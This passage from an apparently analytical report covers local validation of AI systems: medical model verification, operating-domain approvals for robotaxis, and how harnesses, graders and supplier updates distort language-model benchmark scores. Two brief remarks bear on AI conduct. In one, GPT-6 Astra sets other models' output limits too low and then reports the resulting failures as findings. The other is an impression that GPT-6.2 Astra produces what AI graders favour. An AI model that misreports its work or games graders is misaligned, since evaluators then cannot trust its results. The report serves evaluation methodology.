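The first row transfers well. A test with reference cases would find a wrong unit, a missing input or an incompatible image format, such as the PNG files that made the kidney model fail in Toronto. It needs no local diagnoses, so even a small hospital could do it quickly if makers had to supply the cases and expected outputs. The cases would have to pass through the hospital's real data feed, because a test that bypasses it would miss these errors.

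The second row is much harder. Laboratories often verify a normal range by testing samples from 20 healthy people and accepting the range if no more than two results fall outside it. They can use few samples to compare measurements between two instruments because each sample gives a number. If the differences have a standard deviation of 3 units, 20 samples determine the average difference to within about 1.4 units.

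A diagnosis is usually either right or wrong, so each case gives less information than a numerical measurement would. Suppose a maker claims a sensitivity of 80%, and a hospital accepts a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting that claim. If the true sensitivity is 70%, the hospital needs about 110 patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. At a prevalence of 5%, that means testing about 2,200 patients. If the true sensitivity is 60%, it needs about 30 patients with the disease, or 600 in total.

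Verifying a claim this way takes fewer than the 246 patients with the disease needed to estimate sensitivity to within five percentage points. But it is still far more work than most laboratory verifications, and finding no significant difference does not prove that there is none.

The laboratory rule also covers only part of what a hospital wants to know. A laboratory can show that it measures a substance accurately without showing how well the substance predicts a disease in its patients. With AI, the prediction is usually the product, so the same rule applied unchanged would show that the model runs as the maker intended, but not that it is right often enough for local patients.

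### Models that hospitals build themselves

Rules for commercial products are a poor fit for models that an academic hospital builds for its own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb wants these models regulated, but not as commercial devices. Three experts interviewed for the article supported the plan.

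There is a good case for assessing a hospital separately while the model stays at that one site. The hospital has the patients, the diagnoses and the ability to change the model, so it can test the installation directly and retrain the model if it fails. Evidence from other hospitals adds little to the decision whether to retrain.

In Europe, a health institution can make a device for its own patients without a CE mark if it meets certain conditions. For example, it must justify that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. It generally may not transfer the device to another legal entity.

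That boundary matters because the argument for lighter rules no longer applies once another hospital uses the model. The second hospital has different patients and may not be able to retrain the model, so it is in the same position as a commercial vendor's customer. The same problem could arise within one organisation if a large academic network builds a model at its main hospital and installs it at smaller ones.

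UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* argues that medical AI tools should face the same oversight regardless of who builds them. Its example is a sepsis model that used antibiotic prescriptions as a predictor and so relied on doctors' suspicion of sepsis, as the Epic model may have done. An academic team could make the same mistake, so a separate regime for academic tools would still need to test what information the model had at the time of each prediction, even if it dropped the requirement to test at outside sites.

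### Whether hospitals should bear the cost

A serious objection to a national requirement for local testing is that some hospitals may be unable to do it. The American Hospital Association has warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI, according to 24x7. If only locally tested models were legal, these hospitals might have to give up tools that work.

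Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) argues that hospitals will not widely adopt monitoring that burdens their staff too much. It proposes concentrating extra monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and relying on ordinary safety procedures for the rest. This resembles the exemption for simple tests in the laboratory rules.

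Paragon's criterion would be better if it combined the possible harm with how much performance has varied between tested sites. Paragon defines unpredictability as variation in a device's outputs for identical inputs, but the Epic Sepsis Model's problems did not depend on such variation.

A facility may also have too many scanners to test a model separately on each one. At an FDA meeting in 2024, a speaker named Dreyer said his facility had 2,000 scanners and "none of them are the same", according to MedTech Dive. If each scanner needed its own test with 110 patients who have the disease, the facility would need 220,000 such patients for one model. It would instead have to group similar scanners, run reference images on each scanner and collect diagnoses only for a sample from each group.

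Requiring each hospital to verify a model may also be misplaced because a single hospital's test is weak evidence about a product. If 1,000 hospitals tested a model that met its maker's claim, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 hospitals would wrongly conclude that the model fell short. If sensitivity had instead fallen to 70% at all of them, about 200 would miss the decline. An analyst with all the results could avoid most of these mistakes and identify which kinds of hospital had problems, and the maker could then fix the model for all of them.

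These objections count against making every hospital run a complete validation alone, but local data are still needed because a central analyst depends on hospitals for outcomes. A workable rule could require every hospital to run the maker's reference cases and confirm that it defines the disease as the maker does. For riskier models, hospitals would also label a random sample of patients and send the results to a shared registry, and the makers would pay for the work. A hospital with 20 cases a year could then contribute useful evidence, although its own sample would be too small to establish whether the model is reliable there.

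## Approval of automated vehicles and aircraft systems by operating area

Approval of an automated vehicle normally covers only certain roads and conditions, whereas a medical device's clearance covers every hospital that buys it. Engineers call these roads and conditions the vehicle's *operational design domain*. A domain might be the mapped streets of one city, by day or night, at up to 50 miles an hour and without snow. Level 4 vehicles can drive themselves only inside their domain, where they need no human supervision.

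The operating domain limits the claim that a vehicle is safe to specified conditions. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the domain is therefore part of the claim, and that extending the claim beyond it takes additional evidence. Operators can also keep trips within the domain. Kizilirmak (2026) explains in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* that a robotaxi company's software checks the start, destination, route and weather against the domain before it accepts a trip.

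A domain specifies which conditions may occur, but not how often. Two cities in the same domain can therefore have different failure rates, like the two sites with different shares of blurred images.

### Germany's two approvals

German law requires separate approvals for the vehicle and its operating area. The rules are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance that parliament last amended in May 2026.

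The manufacturer first applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority for a vehicle permit. It submits a safety concept, a catalogue of test scenarios, and evidence that the vehicle can handle conditions that may occur in the operating area but that tests cannot reproduce. The authority chooses scenarios from the catalogue to suit the intended area, and some tests must take place in real traffic. The test cases must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than human-driven vehicles.

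The vehicle's keeper, for example a bus company, then draws the proposed operating area on a digital map and applies for approval of that area. A state authority usually decides, though a federal company is responsible for motorways. It has to establish four things:

1. According to its permit, the vehicle can drive itself in this area.
2. The roads meet the technical requirements in the permit.
3. The vehicle will not disrupt traffic or endanger people significantly more than ordinary local traffic does.
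4. No other public interest, such as noise control, stands in the way.

The keeper can register the vehicle only with both approvals and insurance, and needs a further licence to carry paying passengers. The federal authority must consent to any later change to the vehicle. If the keeper uses the automated driving function outside the approved area, the local authority must revoke its approval.

The federal permit can cover many areas, but each area needs its own second approval. The first of the four local conditions requires comparing a description of what the vehicle can do with a description of the area, but it does not require measuring a failure rate there. The ordinance allows a test phase without passengers in the area, and the local authority can ban passengers for an initial period, but neither is compulsory.

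Nobody yet knows how strict the local check will be. In *Simulationsbasierte Absicherung und Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung von automatisierten Fahrzeugen anhand eines praktischen Beispiels* (November 2025), Fischer and Hartmann wrote that all automated driving in Germany had taken place under test permits with a safety driver on board, so authorities had no experience of approving an operating area. Kizilirmak reports that most projects were still trials in September 2026. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the industry association Bitkom calls for fewer duplicate checks. Dropping a second examination of the vehicle would lose little, but the local check is the only step that examines the local roads.

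### California, the UN and the EU

California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves the vehicle and its operating domain together. The manufacturer states the domain in its application and needs separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. The state's utilities commission licenses passenger services, and cities cannot veto any of these approvals.

For years, the DMV also required companies to report disengagements, which occur when automated driving stops during testing and a person takes over. Lin and colleagues point out that these reports can't be used to rank companies, because each company chose its own routes and conditions. California adopted new rules in 2026 that expand safety reporting.

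A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test tools are credible, and monitor and report performance after deployment. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human.

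As of December 2026, the regulation on vehicle approval is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to respond, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

The EU has had its own technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, though they initially covered only small production runs. Member states still decide where the vehicles may operate. Both the UN and EU approvals correspond to Germany's first step, so they do not replace an assessment of the local area.

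### Opening in a new city

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, usually starts in a new city by having people drive its cars to map the streets and record local traffic. It then tests automated driving with specialists behind the wheel, offers driverless rides to employees, and opens to the public. In September 2026, it announced that it would begin test drives in Munich and aimed to open a commercial service there towards the end of 2027.

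Before each release, Waymo tests the new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria. It also compiles a *safety case*, the structured safety argument described earlier. In a new city, Waymo can reuse its driving software, test methods and crash record from other cities, but it needs new maps, local test drives and a crash rate for local human drivers. It calculates the human rate from police reports and mileage for the counties where it operates, so a regulator could have it before the first driverless trip.

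Waymo argues that good results after release build confidence that its approval process will work in new areas. This claim concerns the process, much as internal-external cross-validation tests a way of building models rather than the finished model. Waymo has published crash rates for five cities. Even if a sixth city is exchangeable with these five, the chance that it does worse than all of them can be as high as one in six. Munich, for example, is not obviously exchangeable with them, because it has snowy winters and Waymo says its current cities have no appreciable snowfall.

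### Crash rates by city

The latest independent figures come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body. They cover about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Of the 736 crashes examined, the researchers counted only the 22% that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's own figures cover injury crashes up to June 2026.

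| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Difference | IIHS: difference in police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
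| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not included |

Across all cities, the reduction in injury crashes was 81% in the IIHS study and 82% in Waymo's data. Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that it assumes go unreported. Without that correction, its reduction would be about 74%.

The San Francisco figures differ much more. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, and Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which may account for some of the gap.

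The IIHS figure for Austin means little because Waymo had driven only about 800,000 miles there by January 2025, according to InsideEVs. At the average human rate in the IIHS study, people would have had about three police-reportable crashes over that distance, so a single crash changes the result by about 30 percentage points. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its comparisons because it had driven too few miles there.

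Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Waymo's highest rate is about 1.7 times its lowest, and with only about 180 injury crashes in the data, that difference could be due to chance. The highest human rate is about 3.4 times the lowest. Waymo's percentage reduction relative to human drivers therefore depends heavily on how dangerous local human driving is. Applying San Francisco's 90% reduction to Los Angeles would have given a prediction of 0.25 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's actual rate there is 0.86.

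Crash rates also miss some failures. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta kept passing the extended stop arms of school buses while children were getting off. Waymo had recalled its software over the problem in December 2025, but the April 2026 article describes it as continuing. The table would not have revealed it, because illegally passing a bus seldom causes a crash. Lin and colleagues call this a construct mismatch, in which the event that people count is not the ability they want to assess.

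### The 275 million miles

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are so rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula for failure-free trials, the answer is

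$$n=\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\ \text{million miles}.$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Kizilirmak counts more than 8,000 commercial robotaxis in over 20 cities, mainly in the US and China. Waymo's total driverless mileage rose from 56.7 million in January 2025 to 271.3 million in June 2026. Its figures for December 2025 imply that it drove about 92 million miles in its four oldest cities over the following six months, so the total probably passed 275 million in July.

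In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. If that death counts, the number of miles required rises to about 435 million. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths in the areas where it operates.

The total also combines miles driven by many versions of the software and hardware, because Waymo would have too few miles to assess each version separately. The 271 million miles are therefore evidence about a series of models, and the newest has driven only a fraction of them.

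Miles driven in one city are weaker evidence of safety in another because streets, weather and other drivers differ. Atlanta accounts for only 3% of Waymo's total miles, so problems specific to Atlanta would hardly affect the overall crash rate. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes there, a 100% reduction compared with human drivers. But human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, so a vehicle exactly as safe as they are would have a 15% chance of having none. Waymo's record in other cities makes it more plausible that it is also safer than human drivers in Atlanta, but how much more depends on how similar the cities are.

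### Machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the concept of an operating domain to the machine learning component as well as to the whole aircraft. Under its 2024 guidance, a developer lists the variables that describe the component's operating conditions, with their ranges and, where possible, their distributions. For a camera system that recognises runways, the variables might include distance, angle of approach, light and visibility.

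The developer then has to show that the training and test data cover this domain and represent it properly. A million images from clear days would not be enough if the domain includes fog. Once the system is in use, it should check that its inputs are still within the domain and alert the crew if they are not. Few of the medical models described earlier check whether the conditions they were tested under still hold.

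The check covers only the variables the developer thought to list. Each added variable multiplies the number of combinations to cover, as with the small cells described earlier, so developers have good reason to keep the list short.

### When the description omits the variable that matters

Suppose a vehicle's domain is "urban streets, up to 30 miles an hour, no snow", and the vehicle makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 encounters with a tram. It would make 0.1 such mistakes per million miles in a city where it meets a tram every 10,000 miles, and 100 in a city where it meets one every 10 miles. Both cities fit the description, so a monitor that checks speed, road type and weather would raise no alarm in either.

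The German ordinance requires manufacturers to show, by statistical analysis of validation drives or other driving data, that their list of dangerous scenarios is sufficiently complete. But test drives can rule out only omissions of fairly common hazards. If a company drives a million miles in a new city without meeting a hazard missing from its list, it can be 95% confident that such hazards occur less than about once every 330,000 miles. Waymo drove about 10 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026, so a fleet of that size could still meet about 30 such hazards in six months.

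Monitoring the raw sensor data can help because an autoencoder like the one in the heart-valve study can flag an unfamiliar scene without anyone specifying what makes it unusual. It cannot flag a familiar scene that calls for different behaviour, such as a junction with a different local priority rule. The company has to find those cases by studying local law and driving in the city. Germany's optional ban on passengers lets the company do this before it carries passengers, but pedestrians and other drivers are at risk from the first day.

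## Systems built on general-purpose language models

In November 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. It used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3% in the standard setup, which the test's organiser, ARC Prize, uses to compare suppliers.

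That month the research group Epoch AI also tested six models on tasks from its own work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gives Astra an average of 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable. The software around the model explains the gap in the earlier case, whereas here the tasks were different.

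### One model in many products

A language model's input is everything the surrounding software sends it, including standing instructions, documents, tool results and the conversation so far. If two companies license the same model and their customers type the same question, the model still receives different inputs. A site therefore has to assess the whole application. The same view appears in the FDA's discussion paper on generative devices.

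*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students that shows how much the instructions can matter. Students who practised mathematics with a general-purpose GPT-4 interface did better than the control group during practice but worse once they lost access. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided this harm.

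ARC-AGI-3 gives a cleaner measurement, because the games stay the same. The standard setup carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the previous version of Astra at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
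|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapted setup, the effort level hardly matters. With the standard one, it changes the score by up to 45 points.

The setup can also change which model looks best. In the standard setup, Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra and of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scores 49.8%. With Google's own adapter, Argon scores 97.5%. A buyer who compared that figure with Fable's 81.2% would be comparing two different tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a similar mistake in the outlet's own launch coverage, which set the earlier Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that the setups differed.

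OpenAI had objected to that 7.8% in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of retaining the model's reasoning and condensing old context. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the company argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, and ARC Prize replied that a common setup keeps comparisons fair. Both are right, and ARC Prize now publishes both a standard and an adapted score. The adapted score is more informative for a company that will run the model through OpenAI's interface with these settings. A company whose software discards the model's reasoning after every step should expect a result closer to the standard score.

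Software added by outside developers can change results just as much. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes software that has a model write each game's rules as a program and test that program against what happens in the game. Using two Claude models with unchanged parameters, the system scored 99% on the public games. Part of that score comes from the scoring rule. When the first model scored below 80 on a game, the second model tried it and the better result counted, which raises the average even if the second model is no better than the first.

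Errors in a test's setup can also be mistaken for weaknesses in the model being tested. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch task that required GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

### Test questions and what they stand for

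An index can hide differences that matter to a buyer. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index but three points behind on software engineering. Tests of practical work can also disagree with each other. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes it as substantially ahead of Fable 5.2. This is the reverse of Epoch's software engineering ranking, so one ranking cannot cover all "real work".

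Even within one class of tasks, there are two accuracies to estimate. NIST's 2026 guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation separates *benchmark accuracy*, a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its accuracy on the wider class of questions that the set stands for. Language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so let pⱼ be the probability that a model answers question j correctly. With n questions and r runs of each, the standard errors are

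$$SE_{\text{fixed}}=\sqrt{\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{nr}},\qquad SE_{\text{class}}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{n}+\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{nr}},$$

where the bar means an average over questions. Var(p) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. More runs do nothing to reduce that term.

Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly on every run, fails another 20% on every run, and gets the remaining 20% right half the time. Its accuracy is 70%. If p is the probability that it answers a given question correctly, the average of p(1 − p) across questions is 0.05 and Var(p) is 0.16.

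| Questions | Runs of each | Answers to grade | 95% margin, fixed set | 95% margin, wider class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±4.4 points | ±9.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±1.4 | ±8.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | ±0.4 | ±7.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±1.4 | ±2.8 |

A supplier that runs each of 100 questions 100 times can report a score of 70% with a margin of 0.4 points, but a buyer with other questions of the same kind should allow for a margin of about 8 points. For the same grading effort, new questions narrow the buyer's margin far more than repeated runs do. The variation between questions corresponds to the variation between hospitals, τ, in the meta-analyses.

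Epoch's gap of 17 points therefore looks less certain. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's October round used 11 tasks. If the November round used as many, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% margin on the average difference would be about 17 points. Fable clearly did better on these tasks, but how much better it would do on Epoch's other work is much less clear.

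The 65% is the share of grading criteria that Astra's work met, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece in the October round, so the score there was zero when measured by acceptable work. If the 11 tasks had been chosen at random, zero successes would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with success on up to 24% of such tasks. But they were not random, since Epoch had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Removing tasks that models can do makes a test understate how much of the work they can take over.

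### Whether a conversation has a distribution

Both standard errors assume that the questions come from some definable class. Mukundan and colleagues doubt that the messages in open-ended conversation do. They argue that writing down a probability distribution over all possible messages does not show that future messages will follow it. What users type next depends on their own choices, the model's last reply, the design of the interface and the task. A record of past conversations cannot identify this process. An average benchmark score therefore does not guarantee performance in future use unless someone can justify assumptions that connect the test data to that use.

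The biggest difference between chat and the earlier cases is that the user's messages depend on the model's replies. The expected loss at a site, E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)], has so far assumed that the distribution of cases, Q, does not depend on the model, f, but in chat it does. Suppose an old chatbot asked patients how long they had had a headache, and its replacement asks about their medication. If a tester replays old conversations through the new model, the patient's second message will say how long the headache has lasted, even though the new model asked about medication.

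Mukundan and colleagues' objection is strongest against benchmark questions that nobody drew from actual use, and weaker against samples of real conversations. A supplier can draw a random sample of last month's conversations, have experts judge them and estimate last month's failure rate with an ordinary margin of error. Applying this estimate to next month requires assuming that the failure rate stays stable, as it does for a hospital's patients. The larger problem is that the estimate averages over students, lawyers and patients, so a clinic cannot tell how often the chatbot fails for patients like its own.

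When a language model is used in a bounded workflow, it may be possible to define a defensible distribution of inputs for testing it. For example, a hospital might use a language model to draft discharge summaries. Every discharge produces one record and one draft, and patients and staff largely determine what is in the record. The hospital can do ordinary local validation by drawing 300 discharges at random from last month and having doctors check the drafts. If 12 contain a serious omission, the estimated failure rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 7%.

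Summaries drafted by the model enter the patient's record, and the model may read them at the next admission, so its output is not fully separate from its later input. If a draft changes a "possible drug reaction" to a "drug allergy", later drafts may repeat the allergy as established fact. To detect such errors, the hospital would have to include patients whose records already contain model-drafted summaries in the sample.

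Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require explicit limits on the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions that a claim covers, with evidence that connects the tests to those limits. For the discharge tool, the limits might be as follows:

| Limit | Example | A change that takes the tool outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Draft summaries for a doctor to review | Sending drafts straight to patients |
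| Population | Adults on general wards | Adding intensive care |
| Language | Notes in English | Notes partly in Spanish |
| Interface | Drafts with links to the source notes | Drafts without links |
| Tools | Read access to notes and test results | A search tool for outside records |
| Version | One dated model with fixed settings | The supplier's next release |

Such a list protects users only if it includes the variables that affect reliability, as with the operating domain of an automated vehicle. Mukundan and colleagues cite tests in which language models' legal errors varied across courts, cases and time, so a legal tool would also need a limit on jurisdiction. Where no distribution can be justified, they recommend testing scenarios, which can support narrower claims such as "the chatbot advised emergency care in all 50 simulated heart attacks". The failure-free formula cannot convert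 this result into a failure rate for real users, because the scenarios are not a random sample of real use.

### What tests of applications found

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, reported in 2025, paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testers. The testers usually had to work out which failures mattered for each application before they could measure anything, and they seldom found suitable test data ready to use. The organisers advised checking the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. A chatbot that answers from company documents, for example, may give a wrong answer because it retrieved the wrong document, and a better model would not fix that. The pilot produced mostly practical lessons, which support local testing but do not show how much failure rates differ between sites.

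In a study that Mukundan and colleagues cite, reviewers checked GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency-department visits and found invented content in 42% and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, although the average potential for harm was low. GPT-4 is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models perform. The distinction between errors and harm still applies, because a hospital that counted every omission as a failure would reject a tool whose omissions rarely matter.

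Reliability at a site also depends on the users. In an experiment with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios, also cited by Mukundan and colleagues, people who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group who used their usual resources, even though the models had done well when tested alone. Some users left out important information, the models misinterpreted some of what users told them, and users did not always follow good advice. A test that gives the model a complete case description directly would miss the users' omissions and their failures to follow good advice.

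A larger study, by the clinic company Penda Health and OpenAI, covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. It compared clinicians working in ordinary care with and without a language model that checked their notes and warned of possible errors. According to doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda had also encouraged its staff to act on the warnings, so the result reflects the combined effect of the model, the interface and that encouragement. All 15 clinics belong to one company, use one record system and are in one city, so for a hospital network in another country, the study is closer to a test at a single site.

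### Models as graders

Doctors cannot read every summary, so testers often have a second language model grade the first one's outputs. Suppose the grader detects 80% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. The failure rate it reports depends on the true rate at each site:

| True failure rate | Rate the grader reports |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 35% |

The grader makes the best site look three times as bad as it is and makes the worst look better. A tester who knows the two error rates can correct for them with the earlier formula for prevalence, (t − r)/(s − r), but the error rates may differ between sites. If doctors at the first site use abbreviations that the grader misreads, so that it rejects 10% of good summaries there, it will reject 11.4% of all summaries. Correcting that figure with the usual 5% gives an estimate of 8.5% bad summaries, when the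 true share is 2%.

A grader's errors are harder to correct when they favour one kind of output. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and Epoch grades its tasks by hand. Mowshowitz's impression is that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If so, a grader that agreed with experts about an older model's outputs may be too generous to the newer one. Each site therefore has to compare the grader with its own experts on a random sample of outputs, and repeat the comparison when the grader or the model being graded changes. Prediction-powered inference, described earlier, can then combine the two sets of judgements. The Singapore pilot's organisers also recommended using model graders only with skill and caution.

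### Changes by the supplier

A hospital that installs a conventional model usually knows when someone replaces it, but a company that uses a language model over the internet may not, because the supplier can change the model without changing the product name. The supplier can also change a default setting without changing the model's parameters. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

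Upgrades improve some capabilities more than others. The best score in the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup rose from 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra to 70.3% with GPT-6.2 Astra, but their average on Epoch's work tasks stayed at 65%. Fable's average on those tasks rose from 65% to 82% between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

Where the supplier allows it, a company can fix a dated version of the model and log the version and settings with every output. It can also rerun a fixed set of its own requests on a schedule to check whether the model has changed. Benchmark accuracy is the right quantity to estimate for this check because the requests are the same each time. In the worked example, running each of 100 questions ten times gave a margin of ±1.4 points on the fixed set. The margin on the difference between two such tests is about ±2 points, so a fall from 70% to 66% would be a clear sign that the model had changed,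 even though either figure could be 8 points off as an estimate of accuracy on the wider class of questions.

A stable result on the stored requests does not rule out changes elsewhere. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. A test set of precisely worded questions would not reveal that weakness, so some of the stored requests should be as vague as the ones staff type.
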